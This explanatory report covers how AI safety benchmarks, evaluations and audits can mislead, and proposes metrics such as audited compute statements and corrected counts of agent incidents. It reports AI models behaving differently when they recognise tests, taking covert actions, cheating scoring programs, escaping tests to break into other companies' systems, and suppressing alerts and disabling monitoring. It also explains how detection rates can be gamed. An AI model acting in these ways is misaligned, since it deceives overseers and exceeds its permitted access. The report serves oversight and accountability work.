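| MT-Bench | Gives answers people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its rules | −31.4% |
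| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores correlated more strongly with capability than many capability tests did with each other. The average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

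A property with a high correlation can still be valuable. Users benefit from a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. But the score is poor evidence that the developer did any safety work. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The choice of formula can determine how closely a benchmark's scores correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards the model for being right more often, and it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. On the same test questions, a formula that measures only calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%.

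Warnings from a benchmark's creators did little to prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that give the model enough information to answer, which its creators meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on these comparison questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result. The data-centre industry's warnings against using PUE to compare sites also did little to stop people from doing so.

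### Tests with the same label

Ren and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, but newer studies have found more problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but among benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Two developers could therefore each report a good result for bias on different tests, and a customer would learn very little about which model was less biased.

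A benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than what it was meant to measure did. Benchmarks that used another AI model to grade free-text answers tended to agree with each other, even if one tested refusal and the other tested reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on BBQ tracks its reasoning ability more closely than its results on other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might name the man because it is biased or just because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. Ren and colleagues had concluded that bias benchmarks were mostly not prone to safetywashing, but this result weakens that conclusion for BBQ,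 the bias benchmark whose scores customers are most likely to see.

Weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are badly made, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Bias in hiring decisions and bias in storytelling may be separate problems, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. If so, "bias" is too broad a label for a single published number.

They found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This is a correlation across finished models, so it doesn't show that developers caused it by chasing a score. But if customers rewarded refusal alone, developers could raise their scores by making models more cautious about everything, as in the earlier example of the nurses.

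### When the model can act

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, need different tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks using each one's official code. Three of them had results for the same 18 models, but ranked those models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. But on R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, it correctly judged only 4% of the harmless records safe.

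These results may be consistent, because judging whether an action is safe and acting safely are different skills. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and went ahead anyway. AgentHarm's score also depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model can score well by refusing or by lacking the skill to finish. Lack of skill may explain part of Llama's good score of 0.89, but not all of it, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge and still scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

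R-Judge's headline score has a more basic flaw. The score, known as F1, combines precision (the share of the model's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records it catches). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702, barely better than the program that gives every record the same answer. There is no sign that any developer has exploited this. A steward could prevent it by averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones, which would give the constant answer a score of 0.5.

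Wang and colleagues also nearly published a false pattern. Among their first seven models, the safest on AgentHarm tended to be the worst at clearing harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven would have had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. There are only a few frontier developers, so a comparison of their flagship models has a sample about this small.

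Some narrower claims were better supported. AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, even after controlling for general knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a customer can probably treat a good AgentHarm score as evidence that a model resists such requests, but not that it is safe in general.

### Averages and ceilings

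HELM Safety, a suite run from Stanford, averages the scores from five sets of tests into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that deal with harmful requests. On three of them, the models' average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and nearly every model passed nearly every item. Only HarmBench, where the average was 67%, still distinguished between the models.

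They then tested whether HarmBench measures one thing. If it does, a single "refusal ability" for each model should predict which items it passes. Predictions were clearly better when each model had three abilities, for refusing direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 items they analysed, which matters a good deal to the total. Suppose two models each pass 267 items:

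| | Copyright items passed (of 100) | Other items passed (of 298) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 172 (58%) | 67% |
| Model B | 25 | 242 (81%) | 67% |

A customer worried about weapons or cybercrime should prefer Model B but can't learn that from the published score. A developer could also raise its score by training its model to stop reciting song lyrics, which helps publishers but does nothing about weapons. Stewart and colleagues found this structure in one group of 81 models, so it might differ in another group.

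Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, near the maximum score. When scores are this close, differences in rank may reflect chance more than safety.

The same report found that developers rarely publish results on shared safety benchmarks. It looked at seven well-known models, most of them from late 2025, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities. Almost all the developers reported results on several standard capability tests. Stanford HAI notes that developers do test for safety internally, but seldom in a form that outsiders can compare.

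The missing results aren't necessarily bad, since some tests may be too easy to impress anyone or may not suit the product. Given what Desai and colleagues found about BBQ, customers might not have learned much more from a full table. Reported incidents, a separate measure, rose even as test scores improved. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This is weak evidence that models became less safe, because use also grew and the database depends heavily on English-language news.

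### AILuminate

MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, has made the most complete attempt at a vendor-neutral safety grade. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the creators of an early 2024 version found problems in it that could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the next version, AILuminate.

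AILuminate covers twelve categories of hazard. Five involve physical harm, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. Another five involve non-physical harm, such as hate, defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context. For example, a model may discuss a medical question but fails if it gives advice without a disclaimer.

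For each language, MLCommons wrote 12,000 practice prompts that anyone can use and another 12,000 that it keeps hidden for the official test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends the same split, which lets outsiders judge whether the public questions are sensible. In the MLCommons test, a group of AI models trained for the purpose decides which responses break the rules.

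The grade compares a system with a reference, which combines the two best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 1% of its responses, or 120 times in 12,000:

| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses | Fewer than 12 |
| Very good | Under half the reference's rate | 12 to 59 |
| Good | Half to one and a half times | 60 to 180 |
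| Fair | Over one and a half times | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | Over three times | More than 360 |

A system with 60 violations gets the same grade as one with 180, and a developer whose system has 61 has more reason to improve it than one whose system has 100. Because the scale is relative, grades also don't measure absolute danger. If MLCommons updated the reference as small models improved, a system could lose its "good" grade without changing, as fridges lost their ENERGY STAR label when the threshold changed.

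MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English-language grades for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. None was excellent, four were very good, eight good, two fair and one poor. Mistral Large was fair on its own and good with a filter that checked its output, so the grade depends on whether the tester measures the bare model or the product built around it. Grades can also vary by language. Google's Gemma 2 9B was very good in English and good in French.

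MLCommons chooses systems of public interest, runs the test itself and publishes the grades, instead of having developers submit their own scores. This prevents the private trial runs that caused trouble at Chatbot Arena. But companies can still refuse. With its French results, MLCommons named three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, whose providers had prohibited testing or asked it to leave out the results. Naming them is a sensible policy that takes little effort. It lets buyers see that a provider chose not to be compared, although they can't know whether its system would have done badly.

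MLCommons openly acknowledges that the test uses single, artificial prompts, so it can't detect whether a model would give unsafe answers after a user argues with it at length. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test only isolated exchanges.

A draft companion test measures how a model responds when users try to get round its safeguards. Most models scored good or very good under normal conditions, and nearly all did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. This is probably the more useful result for anyone worried about misuse. But MLCommons doesn't name the models in tests it is still developing, so nobody can use the result to choose between suppliers.

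### When the model recognises the test

A language model may detect a safety test without anyone intending it to, perhaps because the scenario is too neat or resembles tests described in its training data. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. If a model behaves better in a test than it otherwise would, the result is accurate for its behaviour in tests but misleading about its behaviour elsewhere.

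*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) measured this evaluation awareness by giving models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The research team included the head of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Shown one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

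That shows models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that recognition changes what they do. Apollo Research and OpenAI addressed this later in 2025, in a study of covert behaviour, such as a model deliberately withholding information from its user. After training designed to reduce such behaviour, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be undergoing a test, and the researchers found evidence that this belief itself reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for some of the fall.

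A simple calculation shows the effect on a published pass rate. Suppose a model behaves safely 99.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 95% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its published pass rate is

0.4 × 99.5 + 0.6 × 95 = 96.8%

Suppose its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests. The pass rate rises to about 99%, and reported failures fall by more than two-thirds. Both models still behave unsafely on 5% of customers' requests, which aren't tests. Comparisons between developers have the same problem if one company's model is better at spotting tests.

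The bias can also go the other way. A model that treats a scenario as fiction might play along and do something it would refuse to do in a real situation. So nobody can correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness.

Hidden prompts don't stop a model from recognising a test. It would help to publish how often the model mentioned being tested, with separate pass rates for the cases where it did and the cases where it didn't. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the scenarios it recognises may be easier or harder than the others. A developer could also lower the rate of mentions by training its model not to mention tests, which wouldn't make the score more reliable. Until stewards have a better method, a very high pass rate is weaker evidence for a model that often recognises tests than for one that rarely does.

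### One model and three time horizons

Models sometimes cheat on a test, for instance by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. The steward then has to decide how to score the attempt. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

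The rule for counting cheated attempts can change a model's horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the steward discards the cheated attempts, the model succeeds on 40 of 70, or 57%, and its horizon is longer than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer still.

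None of these rules is right for every purpose. The strict rule suits a customer who wants working software, because a cheated result is useless to them. But it may make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the cheated attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats when a task is too hard for it.

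METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are best read as "longer than the tasks can measure". A developer that quoted 270 hours to investors and 11.3 to a regulator would be citing the same experiment both times. The harness caused a similar problem with ARC-AGI-3. Here too, the steward should choose its main rule before seeing the results and publish the other figures beside the main one.

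### Measuring how much AI research AI does

Developers have also begun to publish the share of their own research that AI carries out. This bears on safety because people may have less time to notice and correct mistakes if AI systems speed up the development of their successors. According to Anthropic's index, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026.

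Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, since few outsiders could have estimated it. But the company acknowledges that it defined the index, supplied the data and used its own models to rate the work. So the index isn't vendor-neutral, and outsiders have no second measurement to compare it with. This makes the 26% hard to interpret, though the direction is believable.

The share of work that AI leads depends heavily on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose AI leads 80 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 20 tasks that would each take 20 hours. AI then leads 80% of the tasks but only 17% of the hours (80 of 480). A company could report the first figure to impress investors or the second to reassure a regulator.

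Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of metrics to be read together, because none of them tracks automation perfectly. Some measure how far it has gone:

- how many researchers a company employs, and how they spend their time
- how it divides its computing power between uses
- how much of its research budget goes on capital instead of labour

Other metrics measure whether people are still in control, including how often AI is used for high-stakes decisions, what it has permission to do, how many of its errors get past human review, and incidents in which it subverts the people overseeing it. Anthropic's 26% covers none of these. A company at 50% whose reviewers keep up could be safer than one at 26% whose reviewers have stopped reading the code.

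Metrics are more informative together than alone. If a company uses AI for more of its important decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI's work, the two changes together are a clearer warning than either one alone. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capability research. Safety research may be harder to automate because its progress is harder to measure. If so, a rising overall index could hide a widening gap between the two.

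They suggest that companies report some of the more sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Customers and investors then couldn't reward a company for its figure, which would remove one reason to game it, but they also couldn't compare companies.

A common definition would specify what counts as a piece of research, whether to weight it by time or cost, and what "lead" means when a person chose the question and checked the result. Without one, Anthropic's 26% can't be compared even roughly with Google's statement that AI generates half of its new code, because AI can write most of a company's code while people make every decision. A common definition would also let a second party recheck a random sample of each company's projects.

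## Checking and enforcing what AI developers report

Anthropic rated its own index of AI-led research, but an outside group has checked a related claim. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It let METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

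The public wording was arguably true, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR needed internal documents to find this out, because repeating a public test could not have revealed it, and it needed permission to publish its conclusions.

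### Four levels of assurance

Some audits depend more than others on trusting the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear to readers. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can generally vouch only for a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. To check a compute total, a level 1 auditor might redo the developer's arithmetic, while a level 2 auditor might also look at invoices and interview the engineers.

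Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke a firm's accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board disciplines American accounting firms. An audit's findings would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, because a developer may change its model within weeks.

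These proposals are not binding. Several of the paper's writers work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, though they also know its practical problems better than most people.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into other organisations' systems. In September both companies promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The promises are voluntary, and each company chooses its evaluators.

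Anthropic's programme is further along. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

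METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such outside business ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Donations mean METR doesn't need fees, but it still needs access to models, and a developer could respond to a harsh report by not inviting it back.

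The companies and evaluators also disagreed about who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

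A developer can redact much of the evidence even when the evaluator controls the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers an 11-week study that began before the embedded programme. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, and so increase the risks.

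This is a reasonable objection to publishing everything, but it is also convenient for developers, because outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden evidence would help a rival. METR partly addressed this by saying which kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and whether its conclusions depended on them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. A steward could have every evaluator do the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, so that someone with authority sees the evidence.

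OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

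Assessors have much less access than OpenAI's employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and can talk freely only to employees the company has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

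The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of the four evaluators but considers the terms a retreat from the September promise. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, so they may learn a great deal about its models without being able to vouch for the numbers it reports.

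### The White House accord and binding law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says the accord calls for monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and different auditors can measure different things. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

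Several governments have gone further, but few of their rules have been tested:

- **The EU** can choose its own evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and appoint independent experts to test them on its behalf. A provider that supplies false or misleading information in response to a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
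- **New York's** RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is binding, but relies mainly on developers' own safety frameworks and incident reports instead of audits. The state can fine a developer for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois** has an audit duty that starts in 2028, so it has produced no audits yet. If developers choose and pay the auditors, it could have the same conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.
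- **California** has opted for a registry of auditors. This can help customers avoid unqualified firms, but being on a list doesn't by itself make an auditor independent of the company that pays it.

For a developer with sales of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. A developer that expected to gain $10 million from a false figure might ignore the New York fine but would have good reason to fear the EU's, even if it was unlikely to be caught.

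A published number can also have legal consequences even if no law required the developer to publish it. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. California wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found.

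No court has ruled on these claims. If California wins, a company that voluntarily publishes a misleading safety figure could face a similar suit. That would strengthen the checks on published figures, but it would also give cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to publish fewer.

Some people fear that a voluntary scheme will delay binding rules. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and Europe relied on its carmakers' voluntary target for more than ten years before it set a compulsory one. But the accord's signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Some members of Congress already want compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A voluntary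 metric could help them by showing which duties are practical. The risk of delay seems greatest when a scheme has no deadline, so its steward could announce in advance that it will recommend a law if participation doesn't reach a set level by a set date.

### A compute statement checked against cloud records

A voluntary metric for compute could be an itemised statement. The developer would list all the compute it used for a model, including items that some counting rules exclude, and an auditor would compare the list with the records of the companies that rented out the chips.

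Cloud providers keep billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers can use these records to identify a customer and measure the compute it used, and they can probably develop ways to tell large-scale training from inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't currently see what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation.

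Take the earlier example of a developer whose total was under the EU threshold on a narrow count and over it on a full one. Its main run used 5 million chip-hours. If the rest of the work ran on the same chips at 40% of their peak speed, the full statement would look like this:

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) | What the provider's records can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with repeated calculations | 5.0 | How many operations were repeats |
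| Post-training | 0.7 | Whether its purpose was safety |
| Discarded branches | 1.4 | Whether the developer really discarded them |
| Training the teacher | 0.7 | Which later models it taught |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.3 | Whether the output became training data |
| Total | 8.1 | |

If the developer omitted its discarded branches, its statement would total 6.7 million chip-hours, while the provider's records would total 8.1 million. The auditor would see the gap of 1.4 million chip-hours and could ask how they were used. Relabelling the branches as unrelated research would be harder to catch, because the totals would still match. Synthetic data would be the easiest item to hide, since generating text for training looks much like generating it for customers.

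The auditor also needs records from every provider, because a developer that rents from three companies could show the bills from only two. Leaving one out would be riskier if the auditor compared the statement with the developer's total spending on computing, which its financial auditors already examine.

When a developer owns its data centres, both sets of records come from the same company. Heim and colleagues argue that such a developer shouldn't escape reporting by treating its computing as internal, but requiring a report doesn't give the auditor an independent record to check it against. The auditor could estimate the total from electricity bills and chip purchases. Suppose the developer's sites supply 200 million chip-hours over the period, mostly to answer customers' requests. The 1.4 million chip-hours of discarded branches are 0.7% of that, so with an estimate accurate to within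 5%, the auditor would notice if a data centre were missing but not if the statement left out the discarded branches.

If a developer sent its job records to an outside party automatically as each job ran, it could still label a job falsely, but it couldn't rewrite the records after seeing how close it was to a threshold. Renting from a cloud provider doesn't guarantee an independent check. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing, so they may not want to embarrass it.

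Developers would probably object mainly that the statement would reveal trade secrets. Google withholds its FLOP count for this reason, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. But the full statement needn't be public. The auditor could publish a range, such as 1 to 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and say whether the statement agreed with the providers' records. METR has already made a similar public statement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they learn more than if METR had said nothing.

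Small firms could struggle to pay for audited statements. If preparing and checking a statement costs $300,000, it adds 0.3% to the cost of a $100 million project but 30% to that of a $1 million one. A steward could ask for audited statements only above a high compute threshold and accept the cloud provider's standard usage report below it. Some developers would then try to stay just under the threshold, but this seems better than making the smallest firms pay for audits that regulators have little use for.

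The antitrust objection depends on who sees the developers' figures. Rivals who exchanged detailed, current figures could use them to agree informally on the size of their next models, and competition authorities might treat that as collusion even if the companies' motive was safety. Sharing a rule for counting compute is much less risky than sharing the figures themselves. Each developer can send its statement to the auditor alone, and the steward can wait until a model is on sale before publishing anything about it. The same precaution matters for the providers' records, because some cloud companies also develop AI. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because the proposals would cover only providers and customers with very large workloads.

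### A count of unauthorised actions by AI agents

The second candidate is a count of the serious things AI agents do without permission, such as getting into another company's computers or switching off the software that monitors them. This is closer than FLOP to what the public cares about, but the raw number can be badly misleading. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation. The two figures count different things, and OpenAI may also have looked harder, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents are twenty times safer.

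Even with one definition, the count penalises good monitoring. Suppose two firms each have 20 serious incidents in a year. Firm A detects half of them and Firm B detects 90%, so B reports nearly twice as many. The steward can correct for this by having someone plant staged incidents among the real ones and publishing how many each firm catches:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 20 | 20 |
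| Incidents reported | 10 | 18 |
| Planted cases caught (of 100) | 50 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Corrected estimate | 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 | 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 |

The correction also gives Firm A less reason to weaken its monitoring. Weaker monitoring could improve the raw count, but the corrected estimate would stay about the same because the number of reports and the detection rate would both fall. The published detection rate would also look worse.

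Real results would vary by chance. In about 19 years out of 20, Firm A would detect between 6 and 14 of its 20 incidents, which gives corrected estimates between 12 and 28. Firm B would usually detect at least 16, for estimates between about 18 and 22. A steward should therefore publish a range with each estimate and avoid ranking firms on small differences. Firms that run more agents will also have more incidents, so each estimate needs to be published with a measure of how much work the agents did.

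A larger problem is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. Suppose 10 of Firm B's 20 incidents are of familiar kinds, which it detects 90% of the time, and 10 are of new kinds, which it detects 20% of the time. It reports 9 + 2 = 11. If the testers plant only familiar kinds, they measure a detection rate of 90%, and the corrected estimate is 11 ÷ 0.9, or about 12. The estimate misses eight of the 20 incidents, although nobody cheated. Agents that interfere with monitoring make this problem worse. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Planted cases that don't interfere with monitoring would overstate how well a firm detects agents that do.

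A firm could also inflate its detection rate deliberately. If Firm A planted easy cases and caught 90% of them, its estimate would fall from 20 to 11 without any change in its monitoring. It could also warn its reviewers before a test, or tune its software to recognise staged cases. Or it could flag almost everything its agents do, which would catch every planted case but overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms.

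Most of these tricks become harder if an outside evaluator writes the cases, draws some of them from other companies' real incidents, and plants them at random times without telling the monitoring team. A planted case should count as caught only if a person identifies it as serious within a set time, through the same process the firm uses for real incidents. Publishing the number of false alarms would expose a firm that flags everything. thezvi notes that METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, so some of the expertise already exists. Regular testing would probably require access close to what Anthropic has given METR.

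After detecting an incident, the firm can still game its count of real incidents by classifying a break-in as minor or treating a series of break-ins as one. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so it could count as one incident or as hundreds. An outsider should recheck a random sample of the cases the firm decided not to report, using rules for grouping related actions.

The OpenAI lawsuit gives firms another reason to report less, because the state is using the company's own figure of 80 incidents against it. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of incidents that caused no serious harm, while leaving firms liable for the damage their agents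 do and for anything they conceal. OpenAI published a framework on 16 September in which it promises to err on the side of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and it would find that promise easier to keep if its disclosures didn't add to lawsuits against it.

It may also be too early to write a definition into law. A definition drafted now would probably focus on agents that escape from tests, because those caused the best-known incidents of 2026. It might not cover agents that misuse access they were given for their work, even if such misuse became more common than escapes. Legislators could require the report but let the steward revise the definition every year, with a regulator approving the changes so that the companies whose incidents are counted don't make the final decision.
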